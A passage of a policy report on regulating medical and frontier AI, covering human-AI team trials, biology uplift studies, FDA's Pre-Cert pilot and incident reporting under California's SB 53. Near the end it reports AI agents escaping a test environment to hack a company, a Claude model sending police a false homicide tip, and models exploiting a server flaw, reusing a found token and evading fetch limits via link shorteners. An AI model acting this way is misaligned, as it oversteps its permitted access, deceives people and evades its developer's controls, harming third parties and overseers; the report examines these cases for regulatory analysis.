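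*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main outcome, interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening and the next scheduled round.

| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
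|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, like the tests for updates under a change control plan. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers with AI. The estimated rate was 12% lower, and the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI-supported reading passed narrowly. Radiologists using AI found more cancers with 44% fewer readings, but the trial did not prove that AI-supported reading reduces interval cancers.

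The sensitivity figures need some care because screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer turned up before the next round. The interval cancer rates work out to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other. Some of the remaining extra cancers would probably have appeared later, and others might never have harmed anyone. It is somewhat reassuring that Hernström and colleagues found that the extra invasive cancers were mainly small ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that there was no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers. But the trial covered a single screening round and did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

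The MASAI trial also had no group in which the software worked alone, so it could not measure how much the radiologists added to the number of cancers found. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, did include such a group. One radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than the standard two radiologists, and the AI alone found 2% fewer. Both results were non-inferior to standard reading. In that study, the radiologist added fairly little to the number of cancers found.

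### Better than the person, or better than both

People often confuse two measures of a human-AI team. The first, augmentation, is whether the team does better than the person alone. The second, synergy, is whether it does better than whichever of the two is better alone. If *H* is the person's score, *A* the AI's and *T* the team's, then

augmentation = T − H

synergy = T − max(H, A).

A trial of GPT-4 that Sánchez reviews shows how much augmentation and synergy can differ. Fifty doctors worked through written cases, half with the usual resources and half with GPT-4 as well. The median score was 74% without the model and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Augmentation was therefore about two percentage points (76 minus 74), while synergy was minus 16 (76 minus 92). The doctors must have left a lot of good advice unused, but the trial did not measure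 why.

Synergy between a doctor and software depends on how often the doctor chooses the right answer when only one of them is right. Suppose the doctor is right on 80 of 100 cases and the software on 90. Both are right on 75, only the doctor on 5, only the software on 15, and neither on the other 5. If the doctor chooses correctly in 12 of the 20 cases where only one is right, the team scores 87, which is better than the doctor alone but worse than the software. To beat the software, the doctor has to choose correctly in at least 16 of the 20. Choosing correctly in all 20 would bring the team to 95.

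*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people, AI and the two combined. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, though it usually beat people alone. MIT Sloan, where two of the three researchers work, notes that combinations did best on tasks at which people outperform the AI and on creative tasks, such as producing content. There will be fewer tasks of the first kind as models overtake people.

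These experiments mostly predate today's chatbots, and later evidence is mixed. The GPT-4 trial fits the pattern. But the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which groups combining people and AI models diagnosed more accurately than either alone. The study covered more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. People and models made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out when the researchers combined their answers. This differs from a doctor reading a chatbot's advice and deciding whether to believe it, which suggests that how the answers are combined matters a lot.

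Sánchez offers a plausible explanation for why AI helped in mammography but not with the written cases. A radiologist can check a highlighted spot by looking at it, whereas checking a fluent diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this directly. If it is right, a general-purpose model's output will often be the harder kind to check, because so much of it is fluent argument.

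The measure a regulator should use depends on the decision. If a doctor will make the diagnosis anyway, augmentation shows whether the tool is worth having. Synergy matters when the software could work alone instead. One device already screens for diabetic eye disease without a specialist checking its readings.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

A person who asks a chatbot about chest pain is also part of a human-AI team, but has no medical training to help judge the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested such teams in a randomized study of 1,298 adults in the UK.

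Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone falls ill at home. For each, they agreed on the right course of action from five options, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants then imagined themselves in a scenario, chose one of the five options and named the conditions they had considered.

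The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, which could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group between August and October 2024.

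When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. In the terms used above, augmentation was roughly zero for choosing an action. For identifying a condition, augmentation was negative and synergy was strongly negative. The scoring was generous, since participants needed to name only one condition on the doctors' list.

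Bean and colleagues used the transcripts to find where information was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their scores with the full scenario, so part of the loss occurred before the model gave its advice. In a sample of 30 conversations, users opened 16 with only part of the necessary information and added more symptoms later in just 7 of those. One participant whose scenario described gallstones did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

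The rest of the loss came afterwards, when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did barely better than chance at picking out the right suggestions.

Small differences in wording could also change the advice completely. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o in similar terms, including a terrible headache and a stiff neck. Only one mentioned that the headache had started suddenly. The model's advice to that person was to seek emergency care, and its advice to the other was to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would have asked how the headache began, and developers could train a chatbot to do the same.

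The study also tested two cheaper substitutes for human participants. One was a set of 236 questions from medical licensing exams on the same conditions. The models nearly always scored higher on these than participants did with the models' help, and in several cases the models scored above 80% where participants scored below 20%. The other was a second AI model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but how often they did so in each of the ten scenarios was unrelated to how often real participants did. A developer that relied on either method would have missed most of the problem.

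The models in the experiment are now two years old, and newer ones may do much better. Participants were healthy people paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, without the fear or motivation of having a real one. The scenarios covered common conditions, for which the NHS website is a strong alternative to a chatbot. A chatbot might compare better on a rare disease or in a country without such a site. These limitations don't weaken the case for testing with people, which Bean and colleagues recommend before any public release in healthcare.

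### Uplift studies

Frontier developers have their own version of the human-AI team test, called an uplift study, which measures how much access to a model improves people's performance of a task. They use it mostly for dangerous tasks, such as work related to biological weapons. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the method draws on the randomized trials of medicine and economics. The study compares a group that has the model with a group that does not, and the difference in their performance is the model's contribution.

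A company testing a stroke detector hopes that doctors do better with it, while a company testing a frontier model for biological risk hopes that novices do no better with it than without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the same gain in ability can be good or bad, depending on who benefits and for what purpose.

A small, careless trial mostly hurts the device company that runs it, because the company will struggle to show a benefit. A frontier developer, however, can benefit from running a small, careless uplift study, because it will probably find no significant effect and can present that as evidence of safety.

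The largest trial in a physical laboratory so far avoided many of these weaknesses. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for the research organization Active Site. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants used safe materials to work on five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Half had only the internet, while the rest also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

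The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). But some results suggested that the models helped with parts of the work. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times.

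The trial had too few successes to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and skilled forecasters had also expected far more people to finish, with or without AI.

A non-inferiority test with the sign reversed, like the one for sycophancy, would be a better way to interpret such a result. On the counts above, the upper end of a rough 95% confidence interval for the increase in completion is about seven percentage points, so the trial would pass with a margin of ten points and fail with a margin of five. In relative terms, the trial could not rule out that AI made completion 2.6 times as likely. The margin matters more here than in most device trials, because even a small rise in the number of people able to cause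 a catastrophe may be unacceptable.

Tests on a screen produced very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices answered questions and did computer exercises from eight biology benchmarks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. The two trials used models of about the same age, and much of the gap in results probably comes from the laboratory work itself. Participants in both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching.

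The most recent published trial shows how weak this evidence can still be. Before releasing a model called Beam, its developer asked 20 novices to write plans for a dangerous biological task, ten with Beam and ten with an existing model, Kimi K3. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant, that one participant was a major outlier and that nobody did laboratory work. Even so, it concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The experiment could not show that, because it had no comparison group working without a model.

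Comparing a new model with one already in use resembles FDA's 510(k) process, with Kimi K3 as the predicate. Both methods allow small differences between generations to add up. Adding a group of participants who have only internet access would prevent this.

Even a precise estimate of uplift does not show how much more likely an attack becomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports one attempt to connect the two, based only on opinion. Forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. Device regulators face a milder form of the same problem when they infer a patient's recovery from a faster alert.

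### Choosing the users and the task

A medical device's intended use determines whom to recruit for a test and what they should do. Neither Bean's group nor Hong's had a declared use, so each chose its own. Bean's group tested ordinary adults deciding whether to see a doctor, and Hong's tested novices attempting laboratory work. A regulator could likewise pick a few very common or very dangerous tasks and specify the users for each. Testing people and AI together therefore depends less on a declared intended use than premarket review does.

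However, the results cover only the tasks and users in the trial. Even within Active Site's trial, the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often made errors in a task that required working with genetic sequences. Passing a model in one area of biology would not have justified passing it in another, much as FDA found with radiology software.

Users vary just as much, since a general chatbot is open to everyone from children to virologists. Expert teams may be the more dangerous users of a frontier model, but they are harder to study. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, notes that experts are difficult to recruit and that success is harder to define for novel research than for an established procedure. Its account is by someone who co-authored the Active Site trial and who argues that pilots for such studies should begin now.

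### Models that change before the trial ends

MASAI took almost five years from its first participant to its final results. A trial that long was acceptable for one version of a mammography product, but it would be useless for a chatbot that changes every few months. Even Active Site's eight-week trial was too long. METR counts four frontier model launches during the trial, and participants gained access to two new models partway through, one of them in the final week.

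METR proposes separating the trials from individual releases. Researchers would run a large trial of several models about twice a year and use the results to check whether quick benchmarks still give the right warning. Developers would then run only the benchmarks before each release. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is small for a frontier developer, and adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are there. METR considers skilled staff the main shortage, since four people worked on the trial for more than a year.

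The proposal depends on benchmarks that track what people can do with a model. Bean and colleagues found almost no relationship between the two for health advice, so somebody would have to develop better benchmarks first. METR also limits its proposal to releases that a developer can largely reverse, for example by tightening the safeguards on a model that runs on the developer's own servers. If a developer had published a model's weights, a trial that found a problem six months later would come too late to reverse the release.

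Accuracy tests can also miss updates that change how people and a model work together without changing what the model knows. Some of Bean's participants asked leading questions, such as whether their symptoms could be related to stress. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o might have agreed with more of those guesses while scoring just as well on a medical exam. Repeating a small trial after each update to a model's personality could detect this, and a trial on health advice needs only an online survey.

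### Agents and the shrinking human role

Agents make the human-AI team harder to define, because the person may only give an instruction at the start and an approval at the end. For harmless work, the useful test is whether the person catches the agent's mistakes. Researchers could borrow the design of the mammography experiment by planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many the person notices. This would provide the test that is missing from the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight.

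A supervisor who passes the test may get worse over time. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 doctors who perform colonoscopies (bowel examinations). After their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The study compared the three months before the change with the three months after, so something else may have caused the drop. But if doctors lose skill by relying on a tool that highlights suspicious spots, people who hand whole tasks to an AI agent could lose more, and a single test before release would not detect that decline.

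Agents also limit what existing uplift studies can show about misuse. In Active Site's trial, inexperience partly held novices back, because they had to know what to ask, recognize a wrong answer and carry out the work by hand. Hong and colleagues caution that their results do not estimate what would happen if models came with tools that automate laboratory work. To measure that, researchers would have to compare novices who direct an agent with novices who have only the internet, and test how much of the task the agent completes without help.

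## Lighter review in exchange for monitoring after release

Trials that take months are a poor match for software that changes every few weeks. The lifecycle approach suggests that the regulator examine a product less before release in exchange for the company monitoring it more closely afterwards and fixing what goes wrong. FDA is asking whether to accept more uncertainty before release for devices that use generative AI, so this exchange may become more common. Patients benefit only if the monitoring catches the faults that a lighter review misses.

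### The Precertification pilot

FDA tried an ambitious version of this bargain between 2017 and 2022, in a pilot called Software Precertification, or Pre-Cert. The agency would assess a company first and then review its products lightly or not at all. It chose nine companies for the pilot: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily.

The group was small because of a law on government paperwork. The pilot's closing report, FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), notes in a footnote that a federal agency needs approval from the White House's budget office to request identical information from ten or more organizations. FDA later gave the size of the group as one reason it had so few devices to study.

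The plan began with an "excellence appraisal" of the company. According to RAPS, FDA would judge firms on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity responsibility and "proactive culture". FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* describes the remaining steps. For each new product from a company that passed, FDA would decide whether it needed to review the product before sale. Any such review would be streamlined. After release, data on the product's real-world performance would have to confirm that it was still safe and effective.

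The plan depended on that last step, because without good data from real use a precertified company would simply face less scrutiny. But in a 2020 update, FDA wrote that it needed more testing to understand how health benefits might show up in such data. A company can easily count crashes and log-ins, but it is much harder to tell from those counts whether anyone's health has improved.

Every device in the Pre-Cert pilot went through a full review before anyone monitored it, so the pilot never tested lighter review in exchange for monitoring after release. FDA first reexamined applications it had already decided to check whether a summary of the company's appraisal could have replaced some of the paperwork. It then worked with volunteers applying through the De Novo route for new types of device. For each of these products, FDA did its ordinary review and compared the result with a mock application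 prepared in the Pre-Cert style.

### Why FDA stopped

In its closing report, FDA mostly blames the law, which Congress wrote in 1976 and has amended piecemeal since. FDA could not make the nine companies provide information that existing rules did not require. They volunteered a lot of extra information, but each company provided something different, which made it hard to develop a consistent method.

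Under the De Novo route, FDA could not limit the pilot to the participating companies, because the special controls it writes for a new device apply to every later device of that type. Controls suited to a precertified company would also have applied to competitors that nobody had appraised. *FDA’s pre-cert pilot for SaMD falters over lack of statutory authority* (McCarty, 2022) reported that the agency admitted its lack of legal authority had compromised the pilot.

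FDA concluded that the approach was impractical under current law and asked for new legislation. Because it wanted new powers, it had a reason to blame the law, and some of the problems in its own report had little to do with the law.

FDA began the appraisals without fixed criteria because it didn't want to constrain the design too early, and the results were too vague to support regulatory decisions. It also found that its reviewers could work with either a simple statement that a company had passed or a detailed account of how it had passed. Summaries of intermediate length left reviewers with more questions than answers, especially those who had not seen an appraisal.

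FDA gathered 250 performance indicators and measures that software companies use and sorted them into nine categories, including complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (returns to an earlier version). It learned more from these figures than from the companies' written procedures. A regulator could ask a chatbot developer for the same kind of data without knowing what the chatbot is for. OpenAI's withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o update would have counted as a rollback. Complaints would have been a less reliable signal, since many users liked the flattery.

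The most important finding was that appraising a company can replace only part of the review of its products. FDA decided that appraisals could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It could not yet say even which low-risk devices might safely rely on an appraisal alone. An appraisal could replace repeated paperwork about how a company develops software, which is much the same from one product to the next. FDA used similar reasoning when it rejected Harrison.ai's petition in April 2026, arguing that success with one radiology product was weak evidence about another.

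A company also has to stay in business long enough to do the monitoring. Pear Therapeutics, which sold apps to treat addiction and insomnia, filed for bankruptcy in April 2023, about seven months after the pilot closed.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

The idea of overseeing companies has since returned in AI policy in a different form. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a law on frontier AI should apply to large developers instead of particular models or uses. Their sample wording covers any organization that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

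They prefer this to a threshold based on training compute partly because these thresholds go out of date. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming but almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations that California legislators had proposed that year. Training compute is also becoming harder to define. A regulator would have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computing power that one model used to generate training data for another.

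A law could instead apply to models with dangerous abilities, but a developer could then stay outside it by not looking for those abilities. Rules for particular uses have different drawbacks. Ball and Ramakrishnan use a Texas bill, HB 1709, to show how broadly such rules can apply. The bill covered AI systems that affect access to jobs, among other things, and it defined a decision so broadly that a small business might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a vacancy on social media. Another drawback is that users are badly placed to notice if a model has learned in training to deceive people.

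Their main comparison is between drug and bank regulation. Drug rules apply product by product, which works because a maker's later actions don't normally make a pill it has already produced more dangerous. A bank's failures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so American law regulates many financial institutions as organizations. Frontier AI is more like banking in this respect. So is a lot of medical software, because its maker can change it after sale, which helps explain why FDA found that the rules it inherited fit such software poorly.

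Reviewing each model before release could miss dangers that don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable training method from spies, or overlook an employee who is sabotaging its safety systems. It might also combine a capable agent with a weaker model that can provide dangerous information about biology, when either would be fairly safe alone.

The approach also avoids arguments about when an update becomes a new model. A developer could report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it is training, storing or offering. It would also report big decisions between those dates, whether it called them updates, new models or new products. OpenAI could still have misjudged the April 2025 update as minor under such a rule, but it would have had to file the next scheduled report anyway.

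Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the objection that companies could split their spending among subsidiaries, and reply that banking and employment law already deal with this trick. They admit they have no very good answer to the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to developers too small to be covered. They also leave open what the law should require, which could range from publishing information to the constant inspections and operating licences of nuclear power. Ball joined OpenAI well after the paper came out.

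The failure of Pre-Cert is weak evidence against this proposal. Its legal obstacles came from a statute on medical devices, and a new law on AI could give a regulator the power to demand information from every large developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan also do not suggest that a well-run developer should get its models approved with less testing. An AI law could regulate the company and still require tests of each model, much as banking supervision coexists with consumer protection rules for particular financial products.

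But the pilot is good evidence against exempting a developer's models from testing because its procedures are sound. FDA worked with established companies on fairly narrow software and still found it needed to examine each device's clinical performance and security. General-purpose models behave in ways their developers didn't expect more often than a heart-rate app does, so a regulator would have less reason to rely on an appraisal of the company.

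The pilot also ran into trouble because it started without standards, a problem that AI policy has not solved. ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, complains that no American law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. It adds that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. One proposal, described in Lawfare, would have the industry write the rules through a self-regulatory organization that all frontier developers would be bound to obey. A government agency would supervise the organization and hear appeals. The executive branch is considering such a body. Its members would have the expertise to write specific standards, but also an interest in keeping them easy to meet.

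### What recalls and injury reports can reveal

Accepting lighter review in exchange for monitoring is worthwhile only if the monitoring works, and medical AI has a longer record of monitoring than frontier AI. The evidence comes mostly from recalls, in which a company corrects or withdraws a product, and from reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of the 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by November 2024. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, and the most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. Devices that had not been clinically validated accounted for a disproportionate share of the recalls.

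Companies found the faults and dealt with them, so the system arguably worked. But many of the faults appeared so early that a fuller review might have caught them before patients were exposed. The other 890 devices are also hard to judge. Some are probably excellent, while others may have so few users that nobody has noticed their problems.

Injury reports are even harder to interpret. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) linked 823 AI devices to FDA's public database of adverse events and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, or little more than one per device on average. A handful of devices accounted for nearly all of the reports, so the database holds almost no information about the safety of most medical AI.

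The forms were designed for events that happen to somebody on a particular day, such as a pump breaking. Babic and colleagues point out that AI can fail without such an event. The mix of patients may shift, the link between a test result and a disease may change, or the software may treat two very similar patients differently. FDA's new project with ECRI should be better at catching these failures, because it collects performance data whether or not anyone has complained.

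### How much harm occurs before anyone acts

A rough formula shows what the bargain costs when monitoring relies on reports. Suppose people use a product *N* times a week and a share *q* of those uses causes serious harm. Someone recognizes and reports a share *r* of the harms. The regulator acts after *k* reports, and the fix takes *t* weeks to reach users. The number of harms before the problem ends is then about

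harms ≈ k / r + N × q × t.

The first part is the harm that occurs while reports build up, and the second is the harm that occurs while the company fixes the product.

Suppose hospitals use a diagnostic device 2,000 times a week and it seriously harms one patient in 200, or 10 a week. If doctors report a tenth of these harms and the regulator acts after three reports, that takes about three weeks, during which about 30 patients are harmed. If the fix takes another two weeks, the total rises to 50.

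Now suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations about health a week and causes serious harm in one of every 100,000, or 1,000 a week. Suppose also that only 1% of these harms lead to a report, because the developer rarely learns what a user did next. The regulator gets its three reports in about two days, after 300 harms. If the developer then takes five days to withdraw the update, roughly as long as OpenAI took in April 2025, it will harm about 700 more people. The chatbot's fault is 500 times rarer per use and its regulator reacts much sooner, but about 20 times as many people are hurt.

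Monitoring is still the only practical way to find rare faults in a widely used model, however good the review before release. A test on 600 patients would have a 95% chance of showing the device's fault at least once. For the same chance of seeing the chatbot's fault, a developer would need about 300,000 realistic conversations, followed up closely enough to tell whether they ended in harm. By comparison, Bean and colleagues' trial had 1,298 participants.

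If doctors reported half the harms from the device, the total would fall from 50 to 26. Most of the chatbot's harm comes after the reports have arrived, so faster withdrawal would help more than better reporting. Releasing an update to 1% of users first would help even more, because it would cut the weekly harm by 99% while people looked for problems.

Monitoring after release cannot make up for a danger missed in review if a single failure could kill thousands of people, because the first report might not come until after those deaths.

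### Incident reporting under state law

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the first American law to require frontier developers to report incidents. It recognizes four kinds of "critical safety incident". According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), these include theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth kind, which does not require anyone to be hurt, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

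Developers usually have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The deadline is 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to the National Law Review. Reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services and must give the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies. They must also state whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model, according to the statutory text on Counsel Stack.

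Large developers have a second duty that resembles monitoring more closely. They must send the emergency office, Cal OES, confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These are due every three months by default, though a developer can propose another reasonable schedule.

FDA's rule on device reports is much broader, because it includes malfunctions that have not yet hurt anyone.

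| | California's SB 53 | FDA's device reporting rule |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must report | Death or injury from loss of control or from compromised weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer that materially raises that risk | Death or serious injury that the device may have contributed to; malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 30 days after the company becomes aware |
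| Urgent cases | 24 hours | 5 working days |
| Other sources of reports | Members of the public may report | Hospitals must report deaths; doctors and patients may report |
| What the public sees | Anonymized yearly summaries | A searchable database of individual reports |

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that one has occurred. The state has set up an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. AEI, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

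California's law has produced little public information in its first year. The emergency office has until 1 January 2027 to begin publishing its anonymized summaries, according to the National Law Review, so there is no official count of incidents yet. In the best-known test of the law, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state said the incident did not meet the law's threshold, so no report was required.

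That answer follows from the law's definitions. A model had escaped its developer's control and broken into another company, but a loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured. The drafters were thinking about catastrophes, but a regulator that receives reports only of disasters and injuries will learn very little from the smaller failures that come before them. Aviation and medical device regulators collect reports of malfunctions for this reason.

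OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August, after the hack, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed in 2024. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie report on carrying out SB 53, also calls for California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

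### Claude's false tip to the police

Anthropic's disclosure of 9 October 2026 shows what these rules leave out. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* describes cases in which the company's Claude models did things they should not have done on real websites. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies.

The case that drew the most attention began on 18 July. Anthropic had told one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. The instructions forbade logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The model reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a tip, claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia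 Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the page contained no description.

Other cases involved more technical skill. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's scientific tool, so it found a flaw in a script on the university's server and exploited that flaw to run commands there. Claude Mythos 5 found an access token on a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database behind it without paying the usual fee. In others, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on which pages it could fetch.

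Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It briefed the White House, notified the agencies involved and cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

On the published facts, SB 53 did not require a report on any of these incidents. Nobody was hurt, no weights were stolen and no catastrophe occurred. The false tip deceived the police, but the law covers models that deceive their developer. The link-shortening cases come closest, since Claude got around a limit that Anthropic had set. They would count only if they involved deception and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and neither seems likely. Anthropic might have included the cases from internal use in its confidential summaries to the state. The EU's Code of Practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which might include the university server case, though the "minimal" impact suggests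 it doesn't qualify.

American law therefore did not require the disclosure, and Anthropic chose which cases to describe and how much detail to give. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a lab that works on AI oversight, called the disclosure encouraging but said it underlined the need for independent verification.

Copying FDA's rule word for word would have made only a limited difference here. The rule is limited to death and serious injury, and a false tip in a spam folder would be unlikely to cause either if it happened again. The server break-in might qualify if the next server belonged to a hospital. For the rest, device law would have imposed a more modest duty, which is to keep a file of complaints about the product, decide whether each one is reportable and show the file to FDA's inspectors. Under a similar duty, Anthropic would have had to record every case, and an inspector could have checked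 its judgment that the impact was minimal.

A better rule for AI would keep FDA's test of what would happen if the malfunction recurred, but would cover serious harm of any kind. Breaking into a server would then clearly be reportable. Sending false evidence to the police probably would be too, since a more convincing tip could send detectives after an innocent person. Avoiding a database fee probably would not be reportable.

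Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October, by the department's account. Those nine days are within both California's deadline and FDA's. The police department called the whole delay "unacceptable", but no deadline would have shortened the first 72 days, because nobody at Anthropic knew yet that there was something to report.

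Device makers often learn of a problem from a hospital, which knows what equipment it was using. The Philadelphia police found Claude's false tip in their records only after Anthropic told them about it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model had left the name and contact fields blank, so the police had no clue to the tip's source. Medical devices carry identifying codes. If AI agents similarly had to identify themselves to the websites they use, outsiders could at least tell whom to contact.

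Until then, the developer has to find the problem in its own records, which is difficult at this scale. Anthropic had already been searching for earlier incidents, in which Claude broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be offline. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a fourth, from January, because it overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access. Staff noticed that set in August while gathering material to share with METR, the outside evaluator. Anthropic then ran an automated scan of 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, and found no other case as serious.

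The episode suggests two duties that would make lighter review easier to defend. The first would require developers to search their records for unintended actions on a fixed schedule, instead of after something has gone wrong. The second would require them to give an outside evaluator enough access to check the search. Preparing for such a check led Anthropic to find the incident its own search had missed.

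## Chatbots that give medical advice without being medical devices

Device makers have to keep complaint files and show them to inspectors because their products count as medical devices. ChatGPT does not count as one, although people ask it about symptoms, drugs and test results every day. In September 2026 MedTech Dive reported that commercial chatbots fall outside FDA's purview. This is because FDA looks at what use a company offers its product for, and developers offer general chatbots for no particular use, not because Congress exempted chatbots as such.

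### What counts as evidence of a medical purpose

The FDA infers a product's intended use from what the company says and does. For a product the FDA has not authorized, such as ChatGPT, it can also consider what the company knows about how people use the product. OpenAI knows that people ask ChatGPT about their health, so the FDA could treat that knowledge as evidence that ChatGPT is intended for medical use.

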